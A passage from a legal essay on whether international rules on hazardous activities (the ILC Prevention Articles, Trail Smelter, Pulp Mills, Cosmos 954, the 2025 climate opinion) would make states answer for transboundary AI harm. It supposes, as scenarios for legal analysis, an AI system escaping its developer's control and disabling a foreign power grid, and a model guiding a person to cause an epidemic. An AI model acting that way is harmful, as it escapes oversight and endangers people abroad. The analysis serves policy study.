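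A state is not responsible for unforeseeable consequences, but the ILC defined risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. A ministry's ignorance is therefore no defence if such an observer would have seen the danger. The state must also look for hazardous activities on its territory and keep looking, because a safe activity can become dangerous. The ILC gave the example of a reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and thought new scientific knowledge of a hidden weakness could have the same effect. An AI system whose dangerous abilities were discovered only after its release would be comparable.

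Under Article 4, both governments must cooperate in good faith and, where necessary, seek help from international organisations. The ILC pointed out that the affected state may know best which places on its side of the border are vulnerable. In the case of an AI system, it might know which hospitals or power grids run on outdated software. Because the duty also binds the affected state, it can't withhold what it knows and then complain that the other side took the wrong precautions.

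Article 6 requires the state to make operators obtain its permission before they begin a hazardous activity, make a major change to one, or change a harmless activity into a hazardous one. The ILC's examples of a major change include the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. Operators who started before the rules took effect also need permission, though the state may let them continue while they apply for it. If an operator breaks the terms, the state must respond, where necessary by withdrawing permission and, where appropriate, by banning the activity altogether. Such a ban would come from the state's own law. International law would still permit the activity in general, but the state might be able to take due care in this instance only by stopping it.

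**Risk assessment (Article 7).** The state must base its decision on an assessment of possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. Operators usually carry out the assessment, and national law determines most of what it must cover. But the ILC presumed that the government would designate an authority to evaluate the assessment and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions, so it would not be enough for a state to file a company's safety report without evaluating it.

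**Notification (Article 8).** The state must delay its decision until the countries it has notified respond or their six months to do so run out. The technical information it sends them must include both the raw data and the analysis it relied on. If the state discovers only later that another country is at risk, it must notify that country then. An AI system that could spread over the internet might put nearly every country at risk.

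Under Articles 9 and 10, either state can ask for consultations on preventive measures. One factor they consider is how much each state is prepared to contribute to the cost of prevention. If the affected state offers money, the ILC thought it might be reasonable to expect more expensive and more effective measures from the state of origin, but the offer does not reduce that state's existing duties. A state that holds talks purely for show breaches the duty to consult, even though it could have gone ahead with the activity if honest talks had failed.

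If an affected state received no notification and started consultations itself, an unjustified refusal of its request for interim measures or a temporary suspension of the activity would breach Article 11. A suspension would give the affected state time for the talks and perhaps time to prepare defences.

Under Article 14, a state may withhold information that is vital to its national security, would reveal industrial secrets, or concerns intellectual property. Much of what a neighbouring state would want to know about an advanced AI system falls into one of these categories. But the state must still provide as much information as it can in good faith, which the ILC suggested includes a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. A government could therefore withhold a model's design but still have to warn a neighbour that the model might disable the neighbour's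 power grid.

**Emergencies (Articles 16 and 17).** The state must prepare contingency plans that include early warning systems, and involve affected states and international organisations where appropriate. If an emergency occurs, it must notify the states at risk without delay and by the fastest means it has. The ILC interpreted "without delay" to mean as soon as the state learns of the emergency.

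Under Article 18, the Prevention Articles leave all other treaty and customary obligations intact. The fact that the articles apply to an activity does not show whether another rule prohibits it. A host government therefore cannot treat its compliance with the articles as a complete defence.

Under Article 19, the states may settle a dispute by any peaceful method they agree on. If they can't agree on one within six months, either can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. Each state nominates one member, and the two members choose a chair who is a national of neither state. If one state hasn't nominated anyone after three months, the other may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single person to carry out the inquiry, so a state can't block it by refusing to nominate.

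The states must consider the commission's report in good faith but need not accept it. Pemmaraju recalls that many ILC members opposed compulsory settlement of disputes, but there was general agreement on compulsory fact-finding because the disputes would depend on evidence about the risk. A dispute over AI would probably depend on such evidence too. The ILC described the secrecy provision as an exception to the duties to share information with other states and the public, so the provision would not obviously justify keeping a commission out of a laboratory.

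### Why the company's conduct need not be the state's

Under this view, it matters little that a private company's conduct is usually not attributable to the state, because the wrongful act is the government's own failure to regulate the company. Where private businesses run a hazardous activity, the International Law Commission's commentary to Article 5 limits the state's duty to establishing and applying a suitable regulatory framework. The state does not have to involve itself in operations.

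The ILC's commentary gives the example of a dispute between Germany and Switzerland over pollution of the Rhine by the Swiss company Sandoz in 1986. The Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence, since it had not prevented the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry. Germany did not need to argue that Sandoz had acted for the Swiss state.

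The ICJ confirmed this reasoning in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some participants had argued that states could not be responsible for greenhouse gases that private businesses emit. The court answered that states have a duty to regulate those businesses with due diligence. If a state fails to do so, the conduct at issue is its own failure to regulate, so there is no need to attribute the businesses' conduct to it. For example, a state might be responsible for not passing the laws needed to limit private emissions.

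### What courts have found and ordered

The ICJ first dealt with the duties of due diligence and cooperation in this field in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Uruguay had authorised pulp mills and a port terminal on the river that forms its border with Argentina. Their 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform and involve Argentina first, but Pemmaraju recounts that it did not. Uruguay should have sent its plans to the joint commission set up by the treaty for a preliminary assessment.

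The court found that Uruguay had acted wrongfully by breaching its procedural obligations, but that it had not breached any substantive ones. It held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy, and the ruling did not stop the project. Both countries had to continue cooperating through the commission.

The duties to inform and negotiate in *Pulp Mills* came from a treaty between two neighbours, so this part of the judgment has limited value for a dispute over AI. But the court also said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity could do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. A state that authorises such an activity without an assessment has not exercised due diligence.

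In a 2011 advisory opinion, the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal applied similar duties to states that sponsor private mining contractors. A state is liable only if its own failure caused the damage. The injured party must prove that link, since the chamber refused to presume it, and a careful state does not have to cover what a contractor can't pay. The chamber suggested a trust fund for damage that would otherwise go uncompensated.

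The chamber also treated a state's failure to meet its obligations as a wrongful act even when no damage occurs, and left the consequences to customary law. It held that due diligence includes precaution, so a state breaches its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the scientific evidence is incomplete. It added that this applies outside the seabed mining regulations too. On this reasoning, a government could not justify doing nothing by citing expert disagreement about whether an AI system was dangerous.

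The ICJ returned to the subject in 2015, in a pair of cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Costa Rica had built a road along the San Juan River without first assessing its environmental impact. Neither country proved that the other had caused significant transboundary harm, but the court still found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the impact. The remedy was again a declaration. The court separately held Nicaragua responsible for harm done on Costa Rican territory, because Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty, and awarded compensation in 2018.

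By contrast, the court found that Nicaragua's dredging of the river carried no risk of significant transboundary harm, so Nicaragua had no international duty to assess its impact and therefore no duty to notify or consult Costa Rica. A state complaining about a missing assessment does not have to prove harm, but it must show that the activity carried a sufficient risk.

The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion contains the clearest statement of what the wrongful act is. The court held that a state commits the wrongful act when it breaches its obligations to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. This answered some participants' argument that the law of responsibility was hard to apply because emitting these gases is not wrongful in itself, a premise the court accepted. A state is responsible if it fails to take all measures within its power to prevent significant harm. Such a failure may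 include granting fossil fuel exploration licences or subsidies. If the same rule applied to AI, the wrongful act would be a government's lack of care over a dangerous model, and building the model would not be wrongful in itself.

Some states had argued that the climate treaties, which include a mechanism for "loss and damage", displaced the ordinary rules of responsibility. The court rejected this argument in its opinion because it found no inconsistency between the treaties and those rules, and no discernible intention to exclude the rules. It follows that an international compensation fund for AI accidents would not free careless governments from responsibility unless the states that set it up made clear that they intended this.

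The court was less receptive to compensation without wrongdoing. It did not accept that the polluter-pays principle applies directly between states without a treaty, though it left open that strict liability for lawful but hazardous acts might be developing. An affected state therefore has a more promising claim if it relies on carelessness rather than on harm alone.

*Pulp Mills* and the Costa Rican road case show that a state can breach a procedural duty without proof of harm. Authorities disagree about whether it can breach the substantive duty before harm occurs. Barboza would have required harm before any redress, while the seabed chamber treated a failure without damage as wrongful. The climate opinion can support either side, because the court wrote that a state commits a wrongful act if it does not exercise due diligence, but elsewhere described the wrong as conduct "causing significant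 harm".

### How firm the duties are

Due diligence is a flexible standard. According to Pemmaraju, some ILC members, including James Crawford and Bruno Simma, wanted to make it as specific as possible, and there was some support for legal sanctions for failing to meet it. Several governments, including Russia, Switzerland and Tanzania, considered it too abstract to define except for particular activities. Others recommended transparency and incentives, with sanctions as a last resort, because many states fell short for lack of knowledge, technology or money.

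The standard of due diligence therefore varies with a state's means. The ICJ confirmed this in its 2025 climate opinion, accepting that a state that lacked the capacity to obtain and act on the relevant science may still have exercised due diligence. But the court also expected more of states as they grow richer, and held that they must actively seek the information they need to judge a risk. It said that whether a state had met the standard should be judged objectively, although it conceded that applying the standard could be complex.

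This flexibility causes the most trouble in intermediate cases. A wealthy state that had no licensing system for an activity it knew to be extremely dangerous would have little defence. A court would find it much harder to judge a state that had a licensing system, employed qualified inspectors and accepted a risk that its neighbour found intolerable. The Prevention Articles do not specify how likely a catastrophe may be before a government must refuse permission. A dispute over an AI system could easily be of this kind, with competent experts on both sides whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred.

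There is also no agreed list of hazardous activities. The International Law Commission expected any list to become outdated quickly. It also reasoned that, apart from a few fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight, the danger depends mainly on how and where people carry out an activity. That makes sense for AI, since the same model may be harmless in a translation service and dangerous when it controls a laboratory. But without a list, an affected state has to establish the risk in every case. The state of origin makes the first assessment, and if it finds no significant risk, Article 8 does not require it to notify anyone. A neighbour needs documented reasons to challenge that finding, and these may be hard to collect when the activity is run by a secretive company in another country.

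The most serious weakness is that the articles never became a treaty, so an affected state has to find each duty in customary law or in a treaty. Patricia Birnie and Alan Boyle, whom the International Law Commission quoted in 2006, saw ample authority for treating provisions of the draft as existing law. Boyle's support is notable because he had questioned the separation of liability from responsibility. Court decisions give good support to the duties of due diligence and impact assessment, and to notification and consultation where these are necessary to prevent a significant risk.

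The decisions discussed here give much less support to the more specific procedures. None depended on the six-month wait in Article 8, the suspension in Article 11 or the fact-finding commission in Article 19. An affected state that relied on one of these would probably be told that the ILC had proposed it but governments had never agreed to it. These are the provisions that would help most before an AI accident, because they would delay a project or let outsiders examine it.

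Even so, this view has much better support than the claim that a state owes only compensation. The ILC adopted it in both texts, and the ICJ has twice found states in breach of duties connected with otherwise lawful activities. The main reservation is practical, since in both cases the successful state received little more than a declaration of the procedural breach.

### The ILC's new work on due diligence

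The International Law Commission (ILC) has since taken up due diligence as a separate topic, adding it to its long-term programme in 2024 and its active programme in 2025, when it appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur (ILC, *Due diligence in international law*). The work is still at an early stage. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, covers the history of the concept and its use in environmental, human rights, humanitarian and cyberspace law. During the July debate, her fellow member Oyarzabal (2026) described due diligence as one of the most complex issues in international law today and noted that the report was introductory.

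In a lecture, Ridings, the special rapporteur, asked whether the court had opened the way to a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or had kept due diligence as a standard that applies only where a particular obligation already exists. The answer could matter a good deal for AI. A state that fears a foreign AI system could invoke a general duty whatever form the harm might take. Without such a duty, it must first find an obligation that covers the harm it fears, and most decisions so far have concerned rivers, the seabed and the climate.

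## The view that the separation is mistaken

Several prominent international lawyers have rejected the premise, shared by the two views above, that activities international law does not prohibit form a legal category with its own rules. They think the ordinary law of responsibility could have dealt with dangerous but permitted activities, and that the ILC caused confusion by creating a second subject for them. If they are right, a government that hosts a dangerous AI laboratory gains very little by showing that AI development is lawful, because its neighbours can still argue that its supervision of the laboratory, or the resulting harm, violates international law.

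### Brownlie's objection to "lawful activities"

Ian Brownlie, who held Oxford's chair of international law, called the ILC's work on liability "fundamentally misconceived" in his 1983 book on state responsibility. Walton (2017) quotes the phrase in *Duties Owed*, in an argument about cyber attacks.

Brownlie argued that courts applying international law seldom have to judge an activity as a whole. They look at how a state carried it out, or at the harm it caused. A government may lawfully run prisons, for example, and still break international law when its guards torture a foreign prisoner. The prisoner's claim does not depend on whether running prisons is lawful. Much of the law of responsibility concerns conduct of this kind, so it is hard to say where a separate law of "lawful activities" would begin.

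The ILC's later work on prevention accepted much of Brownlie's objection. The objection still matters for harm that occurs despite due care, which the ILC still kept outside the law of responsibility.

### Boyle and the fear of prohibition

In 1981, Quentin-Baxter explained why he treated liability for lawful activities as a separate subject. If all transboundary harm were wrongful, he wrote, "there would be no need for this topic", because every activity that caused or threatened such harm would be prohibited unless the affected states consented.

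Boyle disputed this reasoning in 1990, arguing that a rule can make harm wrongful without forbidding the activity that caused it. Similarly, in the domestic law of private nuisance, a landowner who uses land lawfully may still have to compensate a neighbour for damage. On this argument, the ordinary international law of responsibility could require a state to answer for the harm a factory causes while letting the factory keep running.

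But Quentin-Baxter's worry had some basis. Under the Responsibility Articles, a state must stop a wrongful act that is still going on. If the wrong consists of injury from a smelter's ordinary fumes, and no filter can remove them, the smelter may have to close. The worry is much weaker for accidents, which are usually over before anyone complains. An escaped AI system falls between the two, since it might do damage for weeks. The host state could meet a duty to stop the harm by helping to shut down the escaped copies, without necessarily closing the laboratory.

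Douglas (2025), in *Killing it softly the ILC’s articles on state responsibility*, finds the problem in the Responsibility Articles themselves and objects to their "one-size-fits-all approach" to the consequences of a breach. In Douglas's view, that approach assumes that the law prohibits the conduct outright and that the whole community has an interest in ending it. If so, the ILC might have avoided the second subject by allowing different breaches to have different consequences.

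Quentin-Baxter's own starting point also left the separation open to criticism. Barboza told the International Law Commission (ILC) in 1985 that Quentin-Baxter had started from a primary rule of the greatest generality, the Latin maxim that people should use their property so as not to injure another's. A state that violates a primary rule normally commits a wrongful act. Quentin-Baxter avoided that result only by denying a right of action for failure to follow his procedures. *The Confusion About State Responsibility and International Liability* (Horbach, 1991) reports that Willem Riphagen, then the rapporteur on state responsibility, called the resulting duties "non-obligations". Horbach found that successive ILC reports had made responsibility and liability increasingly interrelated, but still recommended using the ILC's definitions so that everyone would at least mean the same thing by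 each word.

### Akehurst's more limited disagreement

Michael Akehurst, writing in the *Netherlands Yearbook of International Law* in 1985, is less clearly one of the critics. He rejected part of Quentin-Baxter's reasoning, the claim that "fault" and "no-fault" were unsuitable labels for the two subjects because modern law had to some extent absorbed the idea of fault into other concepts.

But Akehurst saw a practical advantage in requiring payment for lawful acts. "A certain stigma attaches to the commission of an unlawful act", he wrote, in a passage that Walton quotes, and states may refuse to pay because they don't want to admit to one. A government whose national AI laboratory had damaged hospitals abroad might well find it easier to pay if doing so didn't mean admitting that it had acted unlawfully.

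This is a good argument for rules that require compensation without blame, but a weaker one for a separate branch of law, since an ordinary treaty could contain such rules.

### Strict liability as an ordinary primary rule

The Responsibility Articles can accommodate strict liability because they leave fault to the primary rules. James Crawford, the ILC's last rapporteur on state responsibility, described the standards in those rules as "ranging from 'due diligence' to strict liability". States could therefore write strict liability into a primary rule, and the usual secondary rules would apply to any breach.

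States could write the rule as an agreement not to cause significant harm abroad, which would make the harm itself a breach, however careful the state was. The ILC's project on responsibility once included a similar rule, draft Article 23, which Horbach reproduces. Under that article, a state obliged to prevent a particular event breached its obligation only if the event occurred. Alternatively, states could agree to pay for any harm their activities cause. The harm would then create a debt, and a state would breach the rule only if it failed to pay.

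| What the state has undertaken | When it is in breach | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| To take due care | When it is careless, though lawyers disagree about whether harm must follow | Article 3 of the Prevention Articles |
| Not to cause significant harm abroad | When the harm occurs | One interpretation of the *Trail Smelter* award |
| To pay for harm abroad | When it fails to pay | The 1972 Space Liability Convention |
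| Nothing binding | Never | The Loss Allocation Principles |

Besides timing, the choice between the two strict rules may affect whether the state can be excused and how much it owes. If the harm is the breach, the state can plead one of the excuses in the Responsibility Articles, such as an irresistible force beyond its control. A duty to pay may apply regardless, because the accident triggers the debt whether or not it was wrongful. Walton, citing Barboza, notes that responsibility for a wrongful act requires full reparation, which can exceed what a strict liability scheme would award after balancing the states' interests.

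Rosalyn Higgins, later president of the ICJ, preferred a third formula, which leaves out strict liability and defines the wrongful act as a failure to meet the required standard of care that results in harm. This is close to Barboza's early position. It would leave an affected state without a remedy if an accident happened despite proper care, or if carelessness nearly caused an accident but did no harm.

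### How an unpaid debt becomes a wrongful act

The 1972 convention on damage by space objects is an example of the second strict rule. Under Article II, a launching state "is absolutely liable to pay compensation" for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight. According to Horbach, the convention was the first international agreement to impose absolute liability on states themselves.

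Suppose State A launches a satellite with every reasonable precaution, and its debris destroys a warehouse in State B. The launch was lawful and the crash breaches no obligation, but a binding treaty requires State A to compensate State B. State B presents its claim through diplomatic channels, and if State A pays, the claim is settled.

If State A refuses to pay a valid claim, the refusal is a wrongful act, because its own ministries made the decision and it breaches a treaty obligation. State A must then pay what it owes, possibly with interest, and State B may eventually take countermeasures if it meets the conditions for them. State B never has to show that launching satellites is unlawful or that State A was careless. The two states may still disagree about whether the claim is valid or how much it is worth. The convention lets either of them call for a claims commission, but the commission's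 decision binds them only if they have agreed that it should.

The same reasoning fails at its first step if the only text that applies is the Loss Allocation Principles, which are not binding. Suppose that an AI company in State A causes the damage instead, and State A ignores the recommendation to make additional money available. State A owes State B no debt under the Principles, so its refusal is not a wrongful act. The company may owe money under national law, but its debt does not become State A's merely because the company cannot pay. State A could create a debt of its own by signing a treaty, making a clear and binding promise, or agreeing to an arbitration that it then loses. Otherwise, State B has to prove carelessness or find a customary duty to compensate.

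### What states have actually paid

The best-known case is *Trail Smelter*. A smelter in British Columbia released sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay the United States $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments referred the later damage to a tribunal. In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for damage up to October 1937.

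In its final decision of 1941, the tribunal found no further damage up to October 1940 and set out a detailed regime for controlling the fumes. In substance, it also made Canada strictly liable for any later damage, because once the two governments had arranged how to deal with claims, compensation would be due even if the smelter had obeyed the regime.

The *Trail Smelter* decision also supports the critics' argument against the separation. The tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, and stated that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Yet it allowed the smelter to keep operating. Higgins recalled that her generation had learned *Trail Smelter* as a case about responsibility, and that lawyers later moved it into "another category".

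The Trail Smelter arbitration is a limited precedent for AI because Canada had agreed by treaty to pay for the earlier damage and to accept the tribunal's decision on the rest. The tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, which chemists could provide for sulphur dioxide. Investigators might find it much harder to trace damage to a particular AI system.

In Walton's interpretation, by contrast, causing the harm became wrongful only after Canada had failed to redress it adequately. That explains why the smelter could remain lawful, but it is hard to reconcile with the tribunal's words, since the tribunal referred to causing injury and did not mention an earlier failure to pay.

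The Space Liability Convention had its main test in January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris from its reactor. Canada spent roughly C$14 million on the search and clean-up. It claimed C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union under the convention, and also cited absolute liability as a general principle of international law. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just under half the claim, in full and final settlement, without admitting liability.

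Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless, which suggests that strict liability can help a claimant even against a powerful and secretive state. But the settlement does not establish that strict liability applies outside the treaty, since Canada relied on both the treaty and general principles of international law, and the Soviet Union accepted neither ground.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 did far greater damage, but no state brought a claim against the Soviet Union. Walton notes that several European governments reserved the right to bring one. The Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on nuclear liability, which in any case direct claims to the operator.

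Chernobyl is often cited as evidence against a customary duty to pay for harm caused without fault, because the affected governments did not rely on such a duty when they had every reason to. But they did not bring a claim for carelessness either, although the reactor's design and management gave them ample grounds for complaint. They may therefore have held back as much because of politics, or concern about claims over their own reactors, as because of doubts about strict liability. In either case, the affected states bore their own losses.

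States have paid compensation outside any treaty, but many of these payments were voluntary. In 1964 the United States paid $950,000 to the inhabitants of Rongelap Atoll for harm from its nuclear tests, without accepting fault. A payment that a government describes as a gift is poor evidence that it believed the law required one. Better evidence comes from 1968, when Switzerland recognised liability to Liechtenstein after Swiss artillery mistakenly fired shells over the border. But a state that shells its neighbour by accident has probably been careless, so the case is weak evidence of what a careful state owes.

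### How the ILC and governments responded

Ago gave the critics essentially the same answer he had given in 1970, that responsibility for risk has a different basis from responsibility for wrongdoing. This explains why the rules on payment might differ, but it does not answer Brownlie's point, because the same secondary rules apply when a state breaks a primary rule, whatever that rule's basis.

Barboza's replies were mainly practical. Pemmaraju recounts that he had first proposed that states pay because there was no agreed regime for making individuals directly responsible in certain cases. Summing up a 1987 debate at the International Law Commission (ILC), Barboza concluded that the articles should not discourage the development of science and technology, and that prevention should be linked to reparation. In his scheme, a state that had neglected prevention would owe more compensation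 if injury occurred, which gave states a reason to take precautions. But the scheme also confirmed the critics' suspicion that the ILC was treating breaches of duty as something other than wrongful acts.

Rao conceded more on strict liability. In a 2004 report that Walton quotes, he wrote that strict liability for inherently dangerous activities was "arguably a general principle of international law", or could at least be a desirable development of it. For less dangerous but still risky activities, he saw a better case for requiring fault. In its 2006 text, the ILC followed him on strict liability but placed it on operators, and the text was not binding.

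That result reflected what many governments would accept. *Second report on international liability for injurious consequences* (Rao, 1999) summarised their comments from a 1998 debate. China thought the operator must pay if damage occurred despite the state's due care. Argentina disagreed, because in its view even full compliance did not exempt the state from strict liability. Bangladesh argued that a state permitting hazardous activities must be presumed able to deal with the consequences, whatever its level of development. It would have allowed for poverty only in setting the amount of damages. Chile wanted operators, states, insurers and special funds to share the burden.

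Some governments saw the conceptual problem. Guatemala observed that a state that neglected its duties of prevention would have committed a prohibited act, so its responsibility was different from the liability the ILC had originally set out to study. Mexico warned that separating prevention from liability divided questions that belonged together and could weaken the duties of prevention. Japan, however, wanted to keep the distinction and accepted that neglect of prevention was a matter of responsibility. Argentina's position, which the ILC did not adopt, would have given the victims of a state's AI accident a claim against that state even if it had been careful.

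### Walton's proposal for cyber attacks

Walton's article is the closest application of these ideas to digital harm. It is about "low-intensity" cyber attacks by states, which cause real damage but fall short of a use of force or coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Its main example is the attack on Sony Pictures in November 2014, which destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers and cost the company at least $15 million. The US government blamed North Korea, but President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", a term with no meaning in international law.

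Walton argues that a customary duty to prevent and redress transboundary harm already covers such cyberattacks if the harm exceeds what states normally tolerate, even if it is not physical. A state would be absolutely liable for attacks attributable to it, but liable for attacks by private hackers operating from its territory only if it had failed to exercise due diligence. The duty would not cover ordinary espionage, because states have long tolerated it.

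Walton does not discuss AI, but the same distinction would make a government absolutely liable for damage caused by a model from its own laboratory. If the model came from a private company, the government would be liable only if it had supervised the company carelessly. The distinction fits AI imperfectly, because Walton justifies absolute liability partly on the ground that state-sponsored attacks are intentional, whereas an AI system's escape would presumably be an accident.

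Under the proposal, an injured state must first seek compensation, by negotiation or before an international or domestic court. The other state commits a wrongful act only if it fails to provide that compensation, and the injured state cannot take countermeasures until then. Walton wants this delay because cyber attacks are easy to attribute to the wrong state and retaliation can escalate. A state that later takes cyber countermeasures would also be liable for damage they cause to third countries, which is a risk because malicious software can spread beyond its target.

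Walton applies this sequence even to a state that carelessly let private hackers operate. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, would treat that carelessness as a breach at once, and the ICJ's decisions on due diligence support the *Manual*'s position. Walton's approach has a further disadvantage for someone worried about dangerous AI, because nothing becomes wrongful until the damage has happened and the state has refused to pay for it.

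Rebecca Crootof, whom Walton thanks for help with the article, developed a similar scheme called "international cybertorts" in the *Cornell Law Review* in 2018. She too wanted states to be liable for harmful acts and responsible for wrongful ones, partly to make retaliation less likely.

Both proposals need a binding duty to compensate, and Walton's is most vulnerable on this point. Walton relies on the *Corfu Channel* case as evidence that the duty extends beyond the environment and may be strict, but the ICJ based Albania's responsibility on its knowledge of the mines. The argument for two standards draws on Australia's submissions in a case about French nuclear tests that the court never decided on the merits. Alain Pellet, a former member of the ILC whom Walton cites as a dissenting voice, concluded that customary law supports no such liability outside the environmental field. In 2025,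 the ICJ left open whether strict liability for lawful hazardous acts was developing. If Pellet is right, a state that took due care breaches no obligation by refusing to pay for digital damage, so the countermeasures that Walton holds in reserve never become available.

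## Whether the rules on hazardous activities cover AI

A government that hosts an AI laboratory owes the duties in the Prevention Articles only if the articles apply to AI. The International Law Commission gave the Loss Allocation Principles the same scope, so if an AI accident falls outside the articles, its victims also can't rely on the principles, which recommend compensation.

The rules on hazardous activities cover an activity only if international law does not prohibit it, it carries a risk of significant harm, the harm is transboundary, and the harm comes about through the activity's physical consequences. Development of the most advanced AI can probably meet the first three conditions. The fourth is much harder to apply to software.

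### Prohibition, risk and borders

Ordinary commercial development meets the first test because no general treaty forbids it. If a government deliberately used an AI system to destroy another country's power grid, that use would fail the test because the UN Charter prohibits such an attack. This would not disadvantage the victim, which could rely directly on the law of responsibility.

For the second test, the International Law Commission measured risk by combining an accident's likelihood with its severity. A low probability of disaster therefore qualifies, but a very low probability of merely significant harm does not. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI project has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people abroad. The expected toll is a thousand deaths a year, which would surely qualify. But the Commission set no minimum probability for disasters,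 so a government that put the chance at one in a hundred million could still argue that it was too remote to count.

Whether harm is significant is mostly a question of fact. The harm must have a real detrimental effect, measurable by objective standards, on something like health, industry or property. The ILC accepted that what counts as significant can change over time as people come to value different things. For example, a day without computer networks could kill hospital patients now, but might have been only a nuisance to most hospitals in 1990.

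The test of risk is objective, so the articles can apply even if a company sincerely believes its model is safe. But an accident does not by itself prove that the activity was risky. The articles do not apply if no properly informed observer could have foreseen the harm at the time. Many AI researchers have warned publicly about systems escaping control, so a government would find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. That argument might work better for a kind of failure that nobody had described before.

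Under the third test, the harm must occur in the territory of another state or in a place under its jurisdiction or control. The two states need not share a border, so software that spreads over the internet can easily meet the test. Damage to another state's ship or drilling platform on the high seas counts too.

The rules on hazardous activities do not cover damage to the high seas themselves. The ILC considered whether its work on liability should include the global commons, the areas beyond any state's jurisdiction, and decided that they raised different issues and needed separate treatment. One of those issues is who may complain, because the open ocean is not any state's territory. Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, treated this as a key question and found little concrete state practice on the duty to protect such areas.

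There is good authority that the duty exists. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ recognised a general obligation to respect the environment of other states "or of areas beyond national control". The Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, set out the obligation in more detail in a 2025 resolution, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. Under the resolution, the obligation covers low-probability disasters, and any state may invoke a breach because the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole.

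The resolution is not binding, and it protects only the environment. It could matter if a microbe designed with an AI model spread through the open ocean. For most of the disasters people fear from AI, the gap in the ILC's texts makes little difference, because the victims would be in some state's territory.

### What "physical consequences" excludes

The ILC added the fourth test to keep the subject manageable by excluding harm that one state's monetary, socio-economic or similar policies cause in another. In 2006 it added trade policy to the list. When a large country raises interest rates, for instance, firms abroad with debts in its currency may go bankrupt, and the losses can exceed those from most industrial accidents. But governments make such decisions all the time, and a duty to notify and consult every affected state first would apply to nearly everything they do.

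The commentary explains the test in two paragraphs that are hard to reconcile when the activity is AI. In the first, the ILC wanted to require physical consequences across a border that in turn result in significant harm. A model that opened the gates of a foreign dam would meet this requirement, since the water would drown people whoever or whatever gave the command.

In the second paragraph, the ILC added that the activities "must themselves have a physical quality" and that the consequences must flow from that quality. A data centre has physical qualities, since it uses electricity, gives off heat and can catch fire. But the danger people fear from an AI system comes from what the system computes, and the same computation could run on any suitable machine. On a strict reading, the Prevention Articles would cover a data centre fire that spread across a border, but not the model.

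The better reply is that if a model's signals make machinery fail and people are hurt as a result, the chain from activity to injury is physical in every sense that matters to the victims. A broader reply, that computation is a physical process and a model acts on a distant machine by sending signals along cables, goes too far. A bank transfer also consists of signals along cables, and the ILC plainly meant to leave out most financial harm.

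The ILC's reasons for the test support this more moderate reading. It wanted to exclude government policy, and a program that breaks transformers is not a policy. It also acknowledged that it could not forecast every future form of transboundary harm. But a court could still rely on the ILC's own words to read the second paragraph strictly, and a government that wanted to avoid the duties would quote them.

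### The comparison with stockpiled weapons

The ILC illustrated the test with a store of weapons. Stockpiling arms does not entail their use in war, so the chance of war does not bring the store within the articles. But the articles can apply to the store because the nature of its materials creates "an inherent risk of disastrous misadventure", such as an accidental explosion.

The example distinguishes danger that comes from the thing itself from danger that comes from how somebody may later decide to use it. An AI system that escapes resembles the unstable explosive, because its own properties cause harm that nobody has chosen, while a model that a terrorist uses resembles the rifle in the armoury.

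The comparison fails in two ways. First, explosives detonate because of their chemistry, so the example assumes a physical quality that software may not have. Second, an advanced AI system, unlike a rifle, can plan and act for long periods after a person gives it an instruction. If a user asks a model for something harmless and the model causes serious harm while doing it, the danger comes partly from the user's choice and partly from the system. The ILC had no reason to consider such a case in 2001. The harm should probably be treated as an accident, since the user did not choose it.

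### Four cases

No international court has applied the ILC's texts to AI, so the results in this table are predictions.

| Case | Harm abroad | Where the danger comes from | Do the ILC's texts apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes its developer's control and disables a foreign power grid | Deaths, damaged equipment | The system's own behaviour | Probably |
| A third party uses a model to cause an epidemic | Deaths, illness | Another person's decision | Probably not, but arguable |
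| Automation destroys jobs | Lost income | Competition in the market | No |
| A state gains decisive military superiority | None until the state uses or threatens force | The state's later decisions | No |

The power grid failure is the strongest case for coverage. Hospitals lose power, patients die, and equipment may burn out, though nobody intended the harm. The host state's best argument against coverage is the strict reading of "physical quality". It could also argue that the grid failed because its owner had left known weaknesses in the software, but this bears more on causation and on the affected state's duty to cooperate than on scope.

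The result is less certain if the escaped system causes no physical damage, for example if it erases a foreign bank's records. The ILC defined harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, and its 2006 commentary describes property as movable and immovable. It is unclear whether data counts as property, and the loss might look more like the financial harm that the ILC wanted to exclude.

The epidemic is clearly physical harm, but a person has to use the model to cause it, and in the ILC's example the risk that someone will use a weapon does not count. All that crosses the border may be a file or a set of answers, which the user then turns into a pathogen elsewhere. A publisher of microbiology textbooks is in a similar position, and nobody thinks textbooks are a hazardous activity under the Prevention Articles.

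The argument for coverage starts from the fact that human interference does not always break the link between an activity and the harm. If a saboteur opens a valve at a chemical plant and poisons a river, the chemicals still cause the harm. A model that guides an untrained person through each step, corrects mistakes and suggests substitutes for missing materials contributes far more than a textbook. If it would do this for anyone who asked, misuse is a consequence that, in the commentary's words, "may arise out of the very nature" of the activity.

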